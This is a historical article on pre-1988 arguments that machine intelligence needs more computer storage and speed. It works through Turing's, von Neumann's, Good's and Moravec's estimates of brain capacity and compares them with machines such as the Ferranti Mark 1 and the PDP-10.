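# Raw computing power arguments for machine intelligence before 1988

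## Storage, speed and the computers available to AI, 1950 to 1987

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, recognising what a camera sees or playing chess. Between 1950 and 1987 a few researchers argued that success depended on the computers' storage and speed. They wanted what is best known as "raw power", a machine's processing capacity regardless of how cleverly anyone programs it. Most of their colleagues thought the field lacked ideas, or knowledge in a form programs could use, and that bigger machines would not supply either.

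The arguments from hardware come mainly from the mathematicians Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference. Their critics include John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford University, and advocates of knowledge-based programs. Designers of chess programs and parallel computers supplied much of the evidence.

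### Storage and speed

Storage capacity is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a machine can hold. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, defined the capacity of any machine with a finite number of distinct states as the base-two logarithm of that number. The logarithm is convenient because capacities add when two machines work as one, whereas the numbers of states multiply. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. A clerk with 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines and room for 30 digits on a line, can write any of 10^150,000 different texts, so the paper has a capacity of roughly 500,000 bits. Turing gave the capacity of the computer at Manchester, where he worked, as about 165,000 bits, a third of that of the clerk's paper.

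A computer can reach some of its storage much faster than the rest. Turing's inventory for Manchester lists 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits and about 300 bits elsewhere, a total of 174,380. The tracks ran round a rotating drum and held 94 per cent of the total. On the 1949 prototype, according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1*, copying one page of 1,280 bits from the drum to a tube took as long as carrying out 20 to 30 instructions. Turing wrote of a machine already working, but his inventory fits the commercial version, the Ferranti Mark 1, better than the prototype, which never had more than 47 tracks in operation. Our Computer Heritage's *Systems Architecture of the Ferranti Mark I and Mark I\* computers* (2024) lists eight tubes of main storage and 64 drum tracks for the Ferranti Mark 1. That machine reached Manchester in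 February 1951, four months after Turing's paper appeared.

Computer speed in this period was usually measured in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The Ferranti Mark 1 took 1.2 thousandths of a second to carry out a simple instruction, which is about 830 instructions a second, or 0.0008 MIPS. The Engineer's *The world's first general purpose computer* quotes a 1951 report that the machine did 600 multiplications of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, a normal day's work for someone with a desk calculator.

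A slow computer with enough storage can do whatever a fast one does, but takes longer. Turing reasoned that a table can describe any machine that moves between a finite number of states by listing the next state for each current state and input. A digital computer can look up that table repeatedly to work out everything the other machine would do. It needs enough storage and a new program for each machine it mimics. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody has to design a new machine for each new kind of computation.

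Setting speed aside can mean ignoring a large difference in running time. A job of one billion simple instructions would take two weeks on the Ferranti Mark 1. It would take 17 minutes on the older KA model of the PDP-10, the time-shared computer that AI laboratories used in the 1970s. The KA ran roughly a million instructions a second. Both machines would print the same answer if they could hold the program and its data. Lack of storage is a harder limit, because a program that runs out of room stops unless someone adds more.

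Speed matters in its own right when an answer has a deadline. Turing's test of machine intelligence, the imitation game, is a conversation by teleprinter, and an interrogator who waited two weeks for each reply would soon guess that a machine was replying. Turing therefore asked whether a particular computer could play the game well if it had adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program. These are separate requirements, and the first two concern hardware.

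### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Much early AI treated a problem as a search through possibilities. A program playing a board game lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on, building a tree of positions. Each move by one player is called a ply. Suppose each side always has three moves and the program looks two plies ahead. Its moves are A, B and C, and it scores each of the nine resulting positions, with higher scores for positions that are better for the program. The replies to A lead to scores of 4, 7 and 2, those to B to 5, 6 and 5, and those to C to 9, 1 and 8. A sensible opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth 2, B is worth 5 and C is worth 1. The program therefore plays B, even though one reply to C would lead to a 9.

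With three choices at each step, a search reaches nine positions at the second ply, 27 at the third, 81 at the fourth, 59,049 at the tenth and about 3.5 billion at the twentieth. If a KA PDP-10 spent a thousand instructions on each final position, it would search ten plies in a minute and twenty plies in 40 days. Games and practical problems usually offer more than three choices at a step. With thirty choices, six plies already produce 729 million positions. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, because each further step multiplies the work. It affects design as much as games. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, observed that finding the best assembly of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts.

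Brute-force search examines every possibility to a fixed depth. The alternative is to use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that reduces the search without guaranteeing the best answer. If a heuristic let the program discard the least promising of its three moves at every ply, twenty plies would leave about a million positions instead of 3.5 billion, and the 40 days would shrink to 17 minutes. However, the program might discard the winning move.

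Moravec wrote that solving a problem in stages also saves computation. Four separate searches of five steps, with three choices at each step, examine 972 possibilities in total, while a single search of twenty steps examines 3.5 billion. Planning the stages takes some extra work, and the result will probably be clumsier than the best possible design. Moravec thought evolution and engineering both work this way.

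Knowledge-based AI took a different approach to the same difficulty. Its programs store many explicit facts and rules about one field, so at most points they have good reason to choose a particular step and little need to try the others. Expert systems, which apply the rules of human specialists, are the best-known kind. Macsyma, a symbolic algebra and calculus program that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed over ten years, also relied on detailed knowledge of one subject. Moravec (1977) surveyed the field in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES* and rated Macsyma better in many ways than most people with experience of such mathematics. He also found that computers were weakest at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning.

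### The machines

The table shows the computers researchers could buy or share. The relative speeds and dollar prices come from McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which sets the speed of the VAX-11/780, a widely used computer of the late 1970s, at 1. The price of the Ferranti Mark 1 comes from Lean's *Selling electronic brains*. The test times come from Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems*, a study of 1981 to 1984 that timed the same small programs on many computers. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research, and a Lisp machine was a computer built to run it.

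| Machine | Storage in bits | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) | Gabriel's first Lisp test, seconds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferranti Mark 1, Manchester | 174,380 | 830 instructions a second | – | about £3.5 million in today's money |
| PDP-10, KA model | 9.4 million | 0.20 | – | $500,000 |
| PDP-10, KL model | about 120 million at Stanford | 1.47 | 0.48 | $900,000 |
| VAX-11/780 | – | 1.00 | 0.83 | $500,000 |
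| Symbolics 3600 (Lisp machine) | 9.4 million to about 280 million | – | 0.60 | – |
| Cray-1 (supercomputer) | – | 86 | 0.04 | $8 million |

Speed ratings of this kind are rough, partly because an instruction on one computer may do more work than an instruction on another. Moravec's figure of one instruction per microsecond makes the KA a 1 MIPS machine, while McCallum's scale puts it at a fifth of a VAX. Relative speed also depends on the program. The Cray-1 was 86 times as fast as the VAX by McCallum's rating but only about 21 times as fast on Gabriel's test, and it cost 16 times as much. For a laboratory that ran Lisp, the Cray was a much poorer bargain than its rating suggests. However, Gabriel's test measures little besides how quickly a machine calls functions, and the Lisp on the Cray was an early version.

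Software could affect speed as much as hardware could. On the VAX, the same test took 0.83 seconds in one version of Lisp and 8.29 in another with its debugging settings on. Memory made a similar difference. Stanford's KL had a small, fast store, called a cache, in front of its large, slow main memory. When Gabriel switched the cache off, a closely related test went from 0.75 seconds to almost 7, although the processor ran no slower.

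Researchers seldom had a whole machine to themselves. Moravec reckoned in 1976 that time-sharing left each user of a KA with about a tenth of its power. Writing in a convenient programming language reduced that by another factor of ten, and running the program through an interpreter, which translates each instruction as it goes, could leave the user with a thousandth of the hardware's power. Lisp machines were appealing because each gave one person the whole computer. They also eased a shortage of memory. The PDP-10 used 18-bit addresses, so it could address only 262,144 words, however much memory a laboratory bought. The Symbolics 3600 used 28-bit addresses, which reach about a thousand times as many words, and a disk held whatever did not fit in main memory.

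Moravec estimated that the biggest scientific computers of 1977 ran about 100 times as fast as a KA. They sold for around $10 million, and physicists and chemists used them heavily, while AI researchers stayed with the PDP-10. Twenty years later, personal computers costing a few thousand dollars ran at more than 100 MIPS (Moravec 1998, *Power and Presence*), somewhat above McCallum's rating for the Cray-1.

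### Three claims about hardware

People who said that AI needed bigger computers could mean any of three things, and they did not always say which.

People who argued for raw computing power could have meant that large hardware is necessary, so that no program could reach human-level intelligence on a small machine. One success on a PDP-10 would refute this claim, but years of failure would not prove it, because the right program might exist undiscovered. Comparisons with the brain don't prove it either. Moravec estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as a KA10, an early PDP-10 processor. If he was right, a system of that size can be intelligent, but a smaller one might be too.

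A bolder claim is that the programming methods already known would produce intelligence if computers had enough storage and speed. If a very large computer ran those methods and still failed, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The claim is easy to confuse with brain equivalence, the point at which a machine's estimated processing capacity matches that of a human brain. A machine could reach brain equivalence with no useful program to run, which is why Turing's list of requirements includes the program as a separate item.

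The remaining claim, that large hardware is the quickest route to machine intelligence, is a judgement about time and effort. Someone could believe that a perfectly programmed PDP-10 would be intelligent and still advise a laboratory to buy a bigger computer, because the perfect program would take a century to find. Someone who believes that important ideas are missing could also want the bigger computer, to run more experiments and find those ideas sooner.

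The game tree shows why this claim is hard to settle in general. Discarding one move in three cut the twenty-ply search by a factor of about 3,300, while moving from the Ferranti Mark 1 to the KA PDP-10 cut the time per instruction by a factor of about 1,200. A researcher who needs a factor of a thousand may get it from a better rule or a faster machine. Which comes sooner depends on how hard the rule is to find and how fast the price of computing falls.

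## Turing, von Neumann and Good on the size of machine needed

In the last section of his 1950 paper, Turing estimated the storage and speed a computer would need to play the imitation game, and how long people would take to write the program. Von Neumann and Good later estimated what a brain holds or would cost to copy, and their numbers were much larger. Nobody at the time had good evidence about how brains store information, so the reliability of each figure depends on the assumptions used to reach it.

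### Turing's estimate of a billion bits

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, but he offered an analogy with an atomic pile. A neutron entering a pile below a critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds seemed sub-critical to Turing, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few minds respond with a whole theory, and he wondered whether a machine could do the same. The analogy suggests that size alone might change how a machine behaves, but Turing classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not use it in his estimates.

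Those estimates began with the brain. Turing wrote that estimates of its storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and that he inclined to the lower values. He did not explain where the figures came from. The lower end matches one bit per nerve cell. In a 1952 BBC discussion (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004), he treated a digit of storage as equivalent to a nerve cell, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson put the number of cells at 10 to 15 billion.

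Turing thought a machine could play the imitation game with less storage than the brain has. He believed that people use only a very small fraction of their storage for the higher types of thinking, and that most of the storage probably holds visual impressions. A machine in the game answers typed questions and needs few such impressions, especially if its human competitor is blind. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play against a blind man took more than 10^9 bits. That is a tenth of his lowest figure for the brain and about 5,700 times the capacity of the Manchester computer.

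For comparison, he gave the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* a capacity of 2 × 10^9 bits. A printed character chosen from 88 letters, digits and punctuation marks carries about 6.5 bits, so this comes to roughly 310 million characters, or some 50 million words. The comparison makes a billion bits look attainable, since a set of books already held twice as much, but it is not evidence that half an encyclopaedia's worth of facts and instructions would be enough to hold a conversation.

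Turing thought a store of 10^7 bits was practicable with the techniques of 1950. This was 57 times what the Manchester computer had and a hundredth of the billion bits he thought the imitation game might need. The KA PDP-10 of the 1970s still had slightly less than 10^7 bits of main memory, and Stanford's KL had about an eighth of a billion. But Turing included the drum in his figure for Manchester, and if disks are counted too, a laboratory could reach a billion bits long before its main memory did.

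Turing thought that computers probably did not need to become faster. Their counterparts to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times as fast as the cells, and he regarded this as a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed elsewhere. This is the weakest step in his argument, because nerve cells work at the same time, whereas a computer of 1950 did one thing after another. If a single part a thousand times as fast as a nerve cell had to do the work of 10^10 cells in turn, it would be ten million times too slow. The margin is enough only if a program needs just a tiny part of the brain's activity.

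A large store also takes time to search. If each instruction on the Ferranti Mark 1 could inspect 40 bits, one pass through a billion bits at 830 instructions a second would take more than eight hours, too slow for a machine that has to answer an interrogator. In a lecture of about 1951, Turing described a partial remedy. The machine would keep a chronological list of everything people had said to it and everything it had said or done, together with "indexes of experiences". One index might list words alphabetically with the times they had occurred, so that the machine could find similar past situations directly and check how its choices had turned out.

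By January 1952 Turing was more concerned about speed. In a BBC discussion that month, the mathematician Max Newman, who had recruited him to Manchester, argued that engineers were very unlikely ever to make computers more than a thousand or two thousand times faster. Turing replied that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty", but he took some comfort from the fact that brains think within a reasonable time. The Cray-1 later exceeded Newman's limit many times over.

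### The labour of programming and the child machine

Turing gave the figure of a billion bits in the same passage where he wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming", so he did not expect large computers alone to produce intelligence. Engineering would have to advance too, but he thought it unlikely that the advances would fall short.

Turing measured the programming problem by his own output, which was about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. Fifty years was the period in which he expected computers to play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The sum is:

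60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years = 1,095,000,000 digits

This is almost exactly the storage he had allowed for the game, so he was estimating the work of filling the entire store by hand. One person would need 3,000 years to do it, working every day. If the same team worked 250 days a year, it would write only 750 million digits over the same period. With this method, somebody has to write every extra bit of storage the task requires.

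Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and attributed the state of an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If this is right, the program might be short enough to write, and teaching it might take about as much work as teaching a human child.

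Turing expected that finding a good child machine would take more than one attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

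Rewards and punishments could supply only part of the teaching. Turing pointed out that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Conveying a billion bits would take a billion of them, or one every second, day and night, for 32 years. He therefore also wanted other channels, through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. He considered building in a complete system of logical inference too, in which case definitions and propositions would occupy most of the store.

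The child machine saves programmers' time but not much storage, because whatever the machine learns has to be stored. Turing had linked learning to memory size in his 1947 lecture, where he said that experiments with programs that modify themselves could begin once computers had a reasonably large memory. He thought then that a few million bits might allow real progress in a limited field such as chess. So he wanted larger machines partly to find out how to make them learn.

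Turing had little evidence that teaching would be quicker. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. In 1952 he said the machine had learned very slowly and needed a great deal of intervention. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which learning some things would make others easier to learn. He also hoped, without showing it, that a child's brain was like a blank notebook. If a newborn brain contains a lot of inherited mechanism, the child program could be nearly as hard to write as the adult one.

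### The two shortages in Turing's 1951 talk

Turing discussed both the hardware and the program in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He argued that a digital computer could imitate a brain if calculation can predict the brain's behaviour and the computer has enough storage and speed. He thought existing machines might well be fast enough but probably lacked the storage. He said that imitating anything as complicated as the human brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times the size of the one at Manchester, but that a machine no larger than Manchester's would do if engineers found better ways to store information.

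A hundred times the capacity Turing had listed for the Manchester machine is about 17 million bits, or 1/57 of the billion he had allowed for the imitation game. In the 1952 discussion he gave the machine's capacity as half a million digits, and a hundred times that is still only a twentieth of a billion. The figures do not strictly conflict, because the one in the radio talk was a minimum. But imitating a brain ought to take more storage than a typed conversation with a blind man as the rival, so the minimum was very loose. Perhaps Turing wanted a round number for a radio audience. He had not derived either figure from a list of what the program would have to contain.

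Turing explained the difference between the shortages by comparing programming to writing a book. A man with an eventful life needs more paper for his autobiography than a man to whom little has happened, and he has to think harder about what to say. A shortage of paper is normally a technical or financial problem, unless he is on a desert island. Not knowing what to say is a more fundamental problem, and it gets worse if he is writing about a subject he knows nothing about, such as family life on Mars. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write the book about Mars on the desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it.

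He therefore agreed with critics who objected to the phrase "electronic brain" because nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. He believed that somebody would find such a program, and that the process of finding it would be closely related to teaching.

In the 1952 discussion Turing made his strongest statement about hardware. Jefferson had calculated that it would take 20,000 or more Manchester machines to match the number of nerve cells in a brain, but he doubted that size was the only difficulty and thought many of the parts would need a different and more flexible design. Turing answered, "It really is the size that matters in this case." He was relying on his earlier argument that one computer can mimic any other if it has enough storage, so a bigger computer need not be more complicated. Turing was treating storage as a requirement, and he gave no reason to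 think that a larger machine would supply its own program. Newman asked when a machine might stand a chance in the game with no questions barred, and Turing said at least a hundred years.

### Von Neumann's estimate of human memory

Turing's highest figure for the brain is small beside the one that von Neumann (1958) gave in *The Computer & the Brain*. Von Neumann started from the rate at which information might enter the nervous system. A standard receptor, a nerve cell that responds to something like light or pressure, seemed to accept about 14 distinct impressions a second, which he counted as 14 bits. He allowed 10^10 nerve cells and a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds. The total is:

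14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

The arithmetic is correct, and using the exact number of seconds in 60 years lowers the result only slightly, to 2.65 × 10^20. The assumptions are much more doubtful. Von Neumann treated every nerve cell as a receptor for events outside or inside the body. He also assumed that the nervous system never truly forgets, so an impression can leave the centre of attention but stays in memory. He counted each impression at its full value even if it repeated what the same cell or its neighbours had already registered.

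Von Neumann offered his estimate of the brain's memory capacity as a rough guide. He wrote that modern science knew no more about where memory resided in the nervous system than the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. Computers of the time usually needed between 10^5 and 10^6 bits of memory. He thought it reasonable for the brain to need far more, because it also had far more active parts.

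Von Neumann's total is 280 billion times Turing's allowance for the imitation game. Some of the difference arises because Turing was estimating what a machine needs for one task, while von Neumann was estimating what a whole nervous system might retain over a lifetime. But von Neumann's total is also 28 billion times Turing's preferred figure for the whole brain. Spread over 10^10 cells, Turing's figure comes to one bit per cell and von Neumann's to 28 billion. Turing's low figure fits a count of places where the brain might store information, whereas von Neumann added up the signals that might pass through the brain and assumed that it kept them all.

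Later measurements suggest that people remember very little of what they take in. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, judged von Neumann's figure almost certainly too high and preferred a 1986 study by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took tests minutes to days later. To allow for good guesses, he compared their scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent learning it. People retained about two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime this comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits.

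Landauer and von Neumann both calculated a lifetime total by multiplying a rate by a length of time. Their totals differ almost entirely because Landauer used a rate of two bits a second for a whole person, while von Neumann used 140 billion. Landauer's rate is better supported because it comes from tests of what people remembered. Merkle also mentioned estimates based on 10^13 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, with a few bits for each, but he distrusted them because the brain is highly redundant and many synapses may add nothing to its capacity.

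The agreement between Landauer's total and Turing's billion is partly luck. Landauer's tests covered material that people had recently studied and left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Turing was guessing how much storage a machine would need to hold a conversation, including the instructions for using its knowledge. Still, Landauer's result makes Turing's preference for the low end look sensible and removes one reason to think that storage on von Neumann's scale was necessary.

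Von Neumann's comparison of speeds counts against Turing, however. Von Neumann reckoned that artificial components were 10^4 to 10^5 times as fast as nerve cells, but 10^8 to 10^9 times as large. For the same total volume, the brain's components could therefore carry out about 10^4 times as many actions in a given time. He expected an efficient brain to do many things at once and an efficient computer to work more nearly one step at a time. Neither can simply copy the other's way of working, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and a machine that performs simultaneous steps in sequence needs extra memory for intermediate results. Turing's fast components might thus increase the storage he needed.

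### Good's price for an artificial brain

Good, who like Turing had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, started from the idea that the brain's parts work simultaneously. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered how to build a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He thought such a machine might justify an enormous cost because he expected it to design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

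Good suggested that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, which implies ten billion neurons. He separately put the number in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, at about five billion, so the cortex alone would cost fifty billion dollars at the same price. Each cortical neuron has about twenty to eighty dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and thousands of synapses. Good did not explain how ten dollars would buy a part with so many connections.

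Good measured the potential value of an ultraintelligent machine in "keynes", a unit he based on a borrowed estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He thought the machine might be worth a million keynes, although he conceded that its value could be negative. He considered it unlikely that more than about a thousandth of one keynes, or £100 million, would be available to build it. At the exchange rate of the time that was $280 million, enough for 28 million artificial neurons at ten dollars each. To simulate ten billion neurons with this money, the price of each would have to fall to less than three cents.

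Good's case for an "ultraparallel" machine, one with a vast number of parts working at once, rested on a comparison of speeds. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, perhaps a million times the rate of the brain. Dividing the cortex's five billion neurons by a million leaves the computer short by a factor of 5,000, even if one of its pulses did as much as one pulse in a neuron. The thousands of synapses on each neuron would widen the gap. Good therefore called it "fairly probable" that the machine would have to be ultraparallel.

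But he also noted that neurons are unreliable and some die during a lifetime, so much of the brain's activity may serve to guard against errors. A computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations for the same result, and he thought it "just possible" that parallel working would not be essential. He still thought it wasteful to build a machine in which only a small proportion of the components were active at any moment.

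Good worried less about storage. He wrote that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already hold that many without much difficulty. At fifty characters each, ten million statements would take about 3.2 × 10^9 bits, which is close to Turing's figure and far below von Neumann's. Good thought that human memory was most remarkable for how easily people recall what they know. A machine would probably have to be ultraparallel to retrieve its ten million statements as easily. Turing's indexes were meant to make this kind of retrieval less difficult.

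Good proposed connecting the parts by giving many of them tiny radio transmitters and receivers with a range much shorter than the length of the machine. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they used the same or nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would strengthen the connection. Rewarding the machine would improve the tuning, so it would learn from experience and be taught much like a child.

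Good relied more on hardware than Turing had. He suggested that designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the artificial neural network would largely handle meaning itself. The network would still need the right settings and proper connections to its inputs and outputs, and he expected to find those settings by speculation, theory and experiment. A hundred billion dollars would have bought the neurons, but designers would have had to work out how to connect them. Good also wrote that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

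## How Moravec measured the gap between computers and brains

At Stanford, Moravec was writing programs to steer a robot vehicle by television camera, and a large program needed several minutes to process each picture. He explained in 1977 that he often had to process tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, which took hours. Testing an idea that made the program ten or a hundred times slower would have taken days or weeks. This led him to ask how far the computer fell short of an animal that does the same job without apparent effort. He first wrote up an estimate in 1974, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). The 1976 essay contains two calculations, one based on vision and the other on information theory, and he took both to show that the brain was about a million times as powerful as a KA PDP-10.

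### The vision calculation

Nerve cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, carry out simple local operations on an image, such as picking out edges or motion. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, works as hard as the retina, with each layer of cells applying one more operation to the whole picture. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the picture as a million points, or pixels. The cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that one operation needs, and the eye handles about ten images a second. This gives:

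1,000 operations per image × 10 images a second = 10,000 million-pixel operations a second

Each of these operations covers the whole picture, so the total is ten billion single-pixel operations a second.

For the computer, Moravec chose a typical operation that subtracts from each pixel the average brightness around it. A tightly written machine-code program on a KA took at least ten seconds to do this for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds, if the machine had room for it. At eight bits a pixel, the picture would nearly fill the KA's main memory. The KA could therefore complete 1/160 of an operation a second, and the ratio is:

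10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

Moravec then divided by ten, because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. He did not show how he derived the ten. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, wanted a larger reduction and calculated that the brute-force method would take 160,000 seconds for one picture.

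The KA's timing is the most reliable number here, since anyone with access to the machine could check it. Processing 65,536 pixels in ten seconds works out to about 150 instructions per pixel, which is plausible for averaging a neighbourhood. The figure of a thousand layers is much less certain. A single layer working on ten images a second would need about 1.5 billion instructions a second, or 1,500 KAs, and the rest of the ratio comes from assuming that the cortex contains a thousand such layers, all active.

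The result also depends on how people program the computer. Moravec thought that interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. He thought far fewer would be enough if engineers took the machines apart and rewired the components for this one task, and in 1977 he added "perhaps only one!"

### Compute power

Moravec also wanted a measure that would apply to any system, whatever it was made of. He started from the observation that things that compute a great deal change state in complicated and unexpected ways, whereas a stationary rock is highly predictable. Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of several next states, and that a particular next state has probability p and takes time t to reach. Moravec defined:

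compute power = the sum, over all possible next states, of (−p × log2 p) / t

The unit is bits per second. If there are N possible next states, all equally likely and each reached in time t, the formula reduces to (log2 N) / t. This is the logarithm Turing had used for storage capacity, divided by the time t.

A machine that moves every millisecond to one of four equally likely states has a compute power of 2,000 bits a second. If one of the four states has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the figure drops to about 240, because an observer can nearly always guess the next state. A completely predictable machine has a compute power of zero. The compute power of two independent machines is the sum of their figures.

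In one microsecond, a KA can carry out one of about 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast registers for arithmetic) and one of 2^18 memory locations. Moravec treated all 2^27 combinations as leading to different states, which gives:

log2(2^27) bits ÷ 10^-6 seconds = 27 × 10^6 bits a second

He called this an extreme upper bound, because many different sequences of instructions have the same outcome. Often the order of the instructions makes no difference. To see how much this might matter, he assumed that order never makes a difference over a whole second, or a million instructions. A million instructions can be arranged in 1,000,000! ways (a million factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to a million), so the number of distinct outcomes must be divided by that. Dividing the number of outcomes means subtracting logarithms:

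27 × 10^6 − log2(1,000,000!) = 27 × 10^6 − 18.5 × 10^6 = 8.5 × 10^6 bits a second

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on applying the correction over one second. Applying it over a hundredth of a second leaves about 15 million bits a second, and applying it over ten seconds leaves about 5 million. The correction is too severe in one respect, because order matters in real programs, but it ignores other kinds of waste, such as an instruction that overwrites the result of the previous one.

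Memory also limits the machine. The KA's main store holds 9.4 million bits, so at 8.5 million bits a second the machine can run at full effectiveness for only 1.1 seconds. After that it reaches states it could have reached sooner by another route. A disk can supply more information, but Moravec estimated that in normal use it added less than a million bits a second. He settled on a maximum of 10^7 bits a second for the computer at a typical large AI laboratory.

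Time-sharing, a high-level language and an interpreter each reduce the score by about a factor of ten, which could leave a user with only 10^4 bits a second. Moravec explained the losses from languages and interpreters by predictability. A compiler, which translates a program into machine code in advance, produces a stock sequence of instructions for each kind of statement, so the first few instructions make the rest largely predictable. An interpreter repeats its own routines even more often. Predictability explains why the score should fall, but the factors of ten are rules of thumb about lost speed that Moravec did not calculate from the probabilities of particular instructions.

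### Forty billion switches

For the brain, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change about once a millisecond. If every neuron can change independently, the brain can move to any of 2^(40 × 10^9) states in a millisecond, and its compute power is:

40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 10^-3 seconds = 40 × 10^12 bits a second

Moravec described this as about a million times the maximum power of the KA. The ratio is 1.5 million using the KA's upper bound of 27 million bits a second, and 4.7 million using the corrected figure of 8.5 million. Elsewhere in the essay he associated near-human intelligence with a hundred billion neurons, which would multiply either ratio by 2.5.

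In 1977 Moravec wrote that he had derived the factor of one million in two ways. The vision calculation covers only part of the brain, so it is fairer to compare it with an estimate for the visual cortex alone, which has about ten billion neurons according to his later *Ripples and Puddles*. At 1,000 bits a second each, those neurons equal about 1.2 million KAs. The vision calculation gave 1.6 million before the allowance for skipped work and 160,000 after it. The two methods therefore agree within a factor of ten, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both assume that nearly all the neurons are busy nearly all the time.

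### Busy neurons and useful work

A neuron that is equally likely to fire or stay silent in each millisecond fires about 500 times a second. Real neurons fire far less often. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed recordings and energy measurements and used an average of 0.1 to 1 firings a second. According to one study he relied on, an average of 1.8 firings a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

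The result of Moravec's formula depends heavily on how often neurons fire. A neuron that fires once a second on average has a one in a thousand chance of firing in any millisecond, so it is nearly always predictably silent. Its compute power is about 11 bits a second instead of 1,000. A brain with 40 billion such neurons equals 54,000 KAs, but only 7,000 if each neuron fires once every ten seconds.

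Neurons aren't independent either. Carlsmith cited research suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If so, the activity of some neurons reveals a lot about the others, and the compute power falls further.

But treating a neuron as a simple switch also leaves out the work of combining the signals that arrive at its 1,000 to 10,000 synapses before it fires or stays silent. The formula counts only the outcome, which is at most one bit. Carlsmith instead counted signals passing through synapses and got 10^13 to 10^15 a second for the whole brain. Moravec's 40 × 10^12 lies inside that range, although the units differ. He seems to have greatly overstated how often neurons fire and left out most of what happens when they do, and the two errors partly cancel.

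Measuring computation by unpredictability has a more basic problem. A KA that filled its memory with random numbers would score very highly while achieving nothing. If it computed the digits of pi, it would score zero for anyone who knew the program and could work out the next state. Moravec recognised part of this problem. He wrote that the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder". His example was a display that counts 1, 2, 3, 4, which bores an adult but might inform a young child.

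Moravec avoided the problem for the KA by counting every instruction a programmer might have chosen. Compute power therefore measures how many things a machine could do next, but it is a poor guide to how much each of them accomplishes. A long multiplication counts the same as copying a number from one place to another. Doubling the memory adds one bit to every instruction, even if the program never uses the extra memory. On his 1977 chart of machines and animals, the KA comes between a slug and a bee. A sperm whale comes above a human because the scale depends on the number of neurons, not on what the animal can do with them.

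### Counting a computer's parts in the same way

Moravec measured the brain by its individual parts and the computer by its instructions. He also reported what happens if both are measured by their parts. A processor made of 100,000 devices, each able to switch in 100 billionths of a second, has a potential compute power of:

10^5 bits ÷ 10^-7 seconds = 10^12 bits a second

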